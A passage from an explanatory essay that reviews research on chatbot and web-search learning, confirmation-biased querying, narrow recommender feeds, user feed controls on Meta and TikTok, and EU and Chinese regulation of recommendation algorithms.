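| Sentences in the essay leaning towards the person's own view | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
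| Preference for a new article that agreed with the person over one that disagreed, in points on a five-point scale | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

People asked the chatbot more one-sided questions. Sharma and colleagues suggest this is because a chat resembles a conversation, in which people naturally express opinions. One participant told the chatbot that college in America was "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking about student debt. The effect was modest. People made only about three and a half queries each, so a score of 15% means roughly half a query more for their own side than against it.

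The bias in the queries did not carry over into the essays, and changes in people's stated opinions did not differ between the three systems. A neutral chatbot that draws on both sides may have corrected much of the slant in the questions. But chatbot users afterwards had a stronger preference than web searchers for a new article that agreed with them. Each group had about 38 people, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

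Web search users also showed a bias that was not visible in their queries, opening an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed. People can favour their own side when choosing from a list of links, but when a chatbot summarises for them, they do so earlier, when they phrase the question.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot an opinion. When it agreed with the person, 42.9% more of the queries leaned towards that person's view than against it, compared with 15.6% for the neutral chatbot. The essays were also more one-sided (51.7% compared with 34.8%), but that difference was just short of statistical significance. A chatbot that disagreed with people hardly changed what they asked, but their essays were more balanced than the neutral group's, at 15.6%. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the researchers did not assign people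 to all three versions at the same time.

These results and those from *The Washington Post* can both be true, because a reader may come across more topics through AI answers and still ask about each one in a way that favours what she already thinks.

### Summaries and depth of learning

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, who both teach marketing, tested whether people learn as much from a summary as from the sources in seven experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants. As Melumad recounts in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, people researched a practical subject with either a chatbot or a Google search, then wrote advice for a friend. In the first experiment, 1,104 people researched how to plant a vegetable garden.

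The people who used AI spent less time learning and felt that they had learned less. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more generic. Readers who did not know which tool the writers had used found the advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

To rule out the possibility that the AI users learned less only because they received less information, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a ChatGPT-style summary or as a series of linked web pages. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the people who read the summary still learned less deeply. The same difference appeared when everyone used Google, with some people reading its AI Overview and others the ordinary results. Melumad's explanation is that people learn more when they have to find, interpret and combine the information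 themselves.

Writing advice is an imperfect test of knowledge because it also depends on effort, and participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice. People who used the summaries put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it, so some of them may have known more than they wrote. The task came straight after the research, so the experiments provide little evidence about what people remember later. People who used the summaries also saved time, so they may not have learned less per minute.

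People who had read web pages gave more varied advice than people who had read AI summaries. The popularity of items cannot explain this homogenisation among summary readers. People who read the same summary start with the same facts in the same words, whereas people who follow links may stop at different pages and notice different things.

In a smaller study with similar results, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google. The students who used ChatGPT needed less mental effort, but their inquiries had less depth. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A better chatbot might give students better material, but it would not necessarily make them work harder on it.

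Links to sources seem to be a weak remedy, because most people don't click on them. In one of Melumad and Yun's experiments, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that provided links, and only about one in four clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. The group still ended up with shallower knowledge than people who used web search. At *The Washington Post*, about 23% of readers with AI answers opened at least one cited article, a similar share even though they were ordinary readers rather than paid participants. In Sharma's experiment, adding links did not change how one-sided people's questions were.

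Most people don't open the sources behind an AI answer, so what they learn depends heavily on which ones the software chose. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test in which researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI asked six models with web search about the day's news. The models were generally accurate, and their wrong answers usually came from finding unhelpful articles rather than from summarizing articles badly. They did worse when the question contained a mistake, which is a concern when people build in their own assumptions.

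Other research on AI and learning is much more favourable. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, in which using language models in education is associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. Students in a course may use a chatbot to practise, ask for explanations and get feedback, whereas Melumad and Yun's participants mainly used it to avoid reading several web pages. The studies also make different comparisons, and a chatbot can be better than no extra help but worse than a careful search.

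Summaries seem most useful when people also read or watch the source. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which people who watched an educational video did better on an immediate test if they also had an AI-written summary or mind map. Ruth would probably learn more about interest rates from an article with a summary at the top than from either alone, as long as she also reads the article.

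## When a narrow selection is a harm, and what user control changes

Ben listens to almost nothing but jazz. Carla reads three news sites a day and skips every story about politics. Mia is sixteen, has used a short-video app since she was eleven, and mostly watches videos about make-up. All three have narrow media diets, and they might get similar scores on a measure such as the effective number of categories. Most people would worry about Mia but not about Ben, and they would disagree about Carla, so we can't judge from the score alone when a narrow selection is a harm.

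### The case that narrowing wrongs people

Critics of recommender systems give three main reasons why narrowing what people are offered can be wrong. The first is that the software does it without their knowledge. The second is that it shapes their tastes, which the company then uses to justify the selection. The third is that public life needs citizens who come across varied views and have some information in common.

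People often do not know how narrow their selection is. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues tested this in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024), using data from late 2021. They asked 51 Americans who had spent about an hour with a political news recommender whether it had shown them diverse perspectives. Participants generally agreed that it had, but their agreement dropped substantially when they saw a chart of the political leanings of the articles they had received.

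But not knowing is not always a harm. Newspaper readers never knew which stories the editor had rejected. Ben would probably be pleased to learn that the app plays him jazz because he always plays jazz. Cass Sunstein told Mineo that an influence is manipulative if it fails to respect people's ability to reflect and decide, for example by exploiting their ignorance or their focus on the short term. On this view, hidden narrowing wrongs people when they would object to it if they understood it.

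The argument about shaped tastes applies best to Mia. Suppose the app showed her make-up videos because she watched a few when she was eleven. She got to know the presenters, her friends began talking about them, and now she prefers these videos to anything else. The company can truthfully say that it shows her what she likes, but its selection helped to form that preference, so the preference doesn't prove that the selection was good for her.

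Every taste comes from somewhere, though. Ben may love jazz because his father played it at breakfast, but few people would say that makes his taste less his own. A better test is whether people would keep a taste after learning how they got it and trying some alternatives. Ben has heard plenty of other music and still prefers jazz. Mia might pass the test too, but she has had less chance to find out. Emily Weinstein, who studies teenagers' use of technology at Harvard, told Mineo that young people and their feeds shape each other. One 16-year-old described a feed full of posts that made it seem normal to marry at 18 and have children by 20.

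The evidence that feeds create lasting tastes is too weak to support this argument. In the X experiment, people seemed to keep following accounts the algorithm had introduced to them, but most effects of Spotify's podcast shelf shrank soon after that experiment ended. Neither experiment tracked people from childhood, when the effect would matter most.

The argument about public life applies to Carla, because her narrow selection can affect other people. Nobody loses anything when Ben ignores opera, but if Carla votes without knowing what the parties propose, everyone lives under the government she helps to choose. However, she skips politics on purpose, and might do the same with a printed newspaper. Prior's surveys suggest that cable television, even without personalisation, let people who preferred entertainment avoid political news, and that they learned less about politics as a result.

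Giving people shared information can also conflict with giving them varied information. If every reader sees the same ten stories, neighbours have plenty to discuss, but the public as a whole knows about only those ten. Showing each reader a different ten would inform the public about far more, but two neighbours might have no story in common.

### The case for letting people narrow

Defenders of personalisation point out that time is limited. If Ben has an hour a day for music, every opera he plays replaces some jazz. He tried other things before finding what he loved, so his narrow listening may be the result of a successful search. Sunstein says he would be grateful to an algorithm that told him about a new book on behavioural economics, a subject he already knows well.

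People also become experts by specialising. Somebody who has heard 2,000 jazz records notices things in the next one that a beginner would miss. A measure that treats jazz as one category gives this listener an effective number of 1, even if the records range from New Orleans marches to free improvisation. Ten friends who each specialise in a different genre can introduce one another to far more music than ten who all know the same hits.

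If a company or a government adds variety that Ben has not asked for, it is deciding for him what is good for him, which is paternalism. It may also judge badly. Liu and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Munson and Resnick, which suggested that some readers seek out political views they disagree with and others avoid them, so no single level of variety will suit everyone. A government with the power to require balanced feeds could also decide what counts as balance.

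This defence is convincing for Ben. It is weaker for Carla, because other people bear some of the cost, and for Mia, because it assumes her tastes are settled. Another weakness is that every feed has to put something first, so no company can simply leave people alone. If a designer makes one song in twenty unfamiliar, Ben can still skip that song. Google's exploration experiments suggest that a little extra variety need not annoy people.

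### What people click and what they say they want

The defence also assumes that clicks show what people have chosen. But people's stated preferences (what they say they want) can differ greatly from their revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want). In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026), Christoph Trattner, who researches news recommenders, describes somebody whose friend may be seriously ill and who reads everything about the illness for two weeks. The test results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed may keep showing stories about the illness. Trattner adds that people finish a video because they enjoy it, are frightened by it or want to check whether it is true, and that watch time alone can't reliably distinguish these reasons.

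*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted from a news feed with the posts they engaged with. Participants said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating company NewsGuard scores poorly. Of the 38 people who used social media for news and passed the attention check, 34 showed a gap. The researchers excluded the other four because they were studying how people explain the gap, not how common it is.

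They then asked 20 of these people to design a feed for an invented person, so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good. The participants considered their feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one built to maximise engagement. They favoured accuracy and diversity, but also left room for entertaining posts. However, people may choose worthier material for a stranger than they would want for themselves.

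Meta has found a similar gap on a much larger scale. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. When the company's earlier rules classed a video as a true interest, the survey answers agreed only 48.3% of the time. Meta then trained a model to predict the answers, which raised this figure to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the predictions to the ranking raised the number of high ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

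A company can therefore ask people what they want without losing their attention. But the survey covers interests but not breadth, and Mia could honestly give every make-up video a 5. Meta says it still has to improve the diversity of its recommendations.

Stated preferences are not always more genuine than revealed ones. Someone who says she wants documentaries and watches comedies after work may be wrong about what she wants, or she may be tired. The gap between what people say they want and what they choose means that Mia's clicks alone don't prove she has agreed to a narrow feed, but it doesn't show that she wants a broad one. One way to find out what people want is to give them control over their feeds and see how they use it.

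### Sliders for political news

Liu and colleagues did this with 102 Americans, divided at random into two groups. Everyone first answered questions about 11 political topics, such as taxes and abortion. A recommender used the answers to choose articles, one at a time, until each person had voted 30 of them up or down. One group could only vote. The other could also see what the system had inferred about them and use sliders to change the political leaning and amount of coverage for each topic.

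The researchers examined the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each person at the start and end of the session. Each article had a score from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). Extremeness is the average distance from 0, from 0 to 2. Variety is the entropy across the five political positions, scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows the average changes. Some of the figures for voting come from subtracting one published difference from another.

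| Change from beginning to end | Voting only | Voting and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness, everyone | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Extremeness, the third who began with the least extreme articles | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Extremeness, the middle third | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Extremeness, the third who began with the most extreme articles | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Variety, everyone | −0.16 | −0.17 |

People who began with fairly or very extreme articles used the sliders to move towards the centre, while those who began with the least extreme articles moved slightly away from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may prefer a middle level of extremeness.

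The movement towards further extremes is the less certain result. The rise of 0.15 was not statistically significant on its own, and each third had only about 17 people per group. The differences between the two groups within each third were significant by the usual test, but not by the stricter one the researchers used because they made many comparisons.

The sliders do not seem to have caused the overall loss of political variety, although they did not prevent it either. Variety fell just as much among people who had no sliders, and in both groups the loss was equivalent to a little under a quarter of the effective number of positions. According to the paper's summary, moving to the centre came at the expense of variety, and the two can go together. If half of Ruth's articles are far left and half far right, her list has an extremeness of 2 and an effective number of two positions. If she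 moves to purely centrist articles, extremeness falls to 0 and the effective number to one.

The people with sliders felt they had learned more about how recommenders work, but reported enjoying the articles less. The experiment lasted only about an hour, and the system regularly sent people to the sliders, so the results cannot show how many would use them unprompted. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2013 browser tool that showed people the political balance of their reading and helped them broaden it. Telling people that their reading has narrowed may therefore help as much as giving them a way to change it.

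People say they want finer controls. For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with several new settings. One changed how much weight the software gave to different kinds of data, such as searches or friends' activity, and another set whether recent or older behaviour counted more. A diary showed how people's actions had changed their recommendations. Participants said these features helped them understand the system and eased their worries about narrow feeds. The mock-up did not change anybody's real feed, so the interviews show what people hope to get from these controls, but not how they would use them.

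### Topic controls on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok

The large platforms now offer simpler versions of these controls. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* reports that in December 2025 Instagram gave all its American users a panel for Reels in which they can add or remove interests and see sample videos for each one. Instagram has since extended the panel to its main feed and Explore page. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced a similar tool for Facebook. It lists the interests it has inferred from a person's activity in the app, and the person can edit the list or describe in ordinary language what they want to see.

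These requests influence recommendations but don't fully determine them. According to Hutchinson (2026), *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight only for a limited period. Trattner notes that Meta combines people's instructions with its existing signals, and that TikTok says its topic settings do not remove a subject entirely. If Mia asks for less make-up and then watches a make-up video to the end, she can't tell which will count for more.

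A full reset has a similar limit. Instagram lets people clear their recommendations, but the app then starts learning from their behaviour again. In the earlier example of a feed with two topics and no exploration, a reset after ten rounds would restore an even split, but ten rounds later topic A would again fill 88% of the feed.

Trattner argues that a request to remove a topic should stay in force until the person changes it, and that platforms should explain what will replace the topic. He also proposes testing whether the controls work as promised, for instance by checking whether an excluded topic comes back early. In its announcements, Meta explains how its controls work but offers little evidence on whether they make feeds broader or narrower. They could do either. Mia might use them to find climbing videos, while Carla might use them to remove the last few political stories from her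 feed. The controls also don't help people who never open the settings.

### The right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some user control compulsory. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Article 38 applies only to the largest platforms and search engines, those that about 10% or more of the EU's population use each month. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what somebody will like. The European Commission enforces these duties on the largest services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list of the largest services.

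A feed without profiling may not be varied. A list of the most popular videos would satisfy the rule and show everybody the same few things. A chronological feed would also satisfy it but, as in Omar's case, may still reflect the old algorithm's suggestions. The rule protects people's ability to refuse personalisation and leaves the breadth of what they see up to them.

The Commission's best-known actions so far have concerned other duties. It fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, and the United States is supporting Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). It has also preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook break the law with features that encourage addictive use (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*).

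The clearest victory on the choice of feed came from a private lawsuit. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in 2025 because its apps made it hard to choose another feed and to keep that choice. The court ordered Meta to let people switch easily where they see the feed, and to keep their choice when they read messages or close the app. An appeal court upheld the order and doubled the penalty for breaking it. The group's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that at least 4% of users still had the old design two months after many others had received the new one, but that Meta now seems to comply.

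Meta has taken the case to the highest court. The result matters because, Peers writes, the case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act themselves. If they can't, people who want a lasting choice of feed will have to wait for the Commission to act.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further for teenagers such as Mia. They recommend that platforms let minors reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that feedback from minors have quick and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it judges whether a platform protects minors as the Act requires. Australia has proposed a law that would let users opt out of recommendation algorithms.

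### China's campaign against information cocoons

China regulates both individual choice and the content of the default feed. Since March 2022, its rules on algorithmic recommendation have required companies to offer either recommendations that don't target personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. People must also be able to choose or delete the labels the software has attached to them.

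In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies began a campaign, due to run until February 2025, that named "information cocoons" as a problem. The agencies told platforms to make recommendations more varied and to stop pushing very similar material that keeps people hooked. Sunstein's term originally described what people choose for themselves, but the agencies placed the responsibility on the companies.

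Unlike the European option, this approach can help people who never open the settings. It also raises the most serious form of the paternalism objection, because the government that decides which kinds of variety are acceptable also censors political content. The campaign set no numerical standard for variety, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether a platform has complied. In *PersonaAct* (2026), simulated viewers on Bilibili still saw fewer and fewer categories, though their feeds might have narrowed more without the campaign.

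### News recommenders built for variety

Newspapers and public broadcasters can build variety into their own recommendations without a government order. Readers may object less, because they already expect an editor to decide what is important. But the editors must first decide what kind of variety they want. *Recommenders with a mission* by Vrijenhoek and colleagues separates fragmentation, which is how much readers differ in the news events they see, from representation, which is how well the selection covers different viewpoints. An editor who thinks citizens need a common conversation would keep fragmentation low and make sure that Carla sees the main political story of the day, while one who thinks news should serve each person's own interests could leave it out.

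Tests give only limited support to such designs. The balanced recommender that Ludwig and colleagues tested had mixed effects on political hostility in Germany and no significant effect in the United States. Personalisation narrowed what individuals read in the experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, so keeping part of the page the same for everyone may preserve some breadth.

Readers can also undo the variety that a recommender supplies. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined records from a mobile news app covering 1,583 users and 17,512 clicks from January to June 2026. Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks for each person, and measured concentration by summing the squared shares of the news categories. Among the 251 people with enough data, the figure was 0.082 higher for clicks than for recommendations. If recommendations were spread evenly over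 four categories, a gap this large would make clicks about as concentrated as an even spread over three.

Personalised lists also accounted for little of what people opened. On days when the app had generated a list for someone, only 11.29% of the articles they clicked were on it, compared with 9.13% if the list had been a random draw from the articles available. People also found articles through headlines, category pages, notifications and other parts of the app. Park could not tell whether people saw an article on the list before they clicked it, or whether they read what they opened. Still, adding variety to the personalised list may change little of what a newspaper's readers read unless its headlines and notifications become more varied too.
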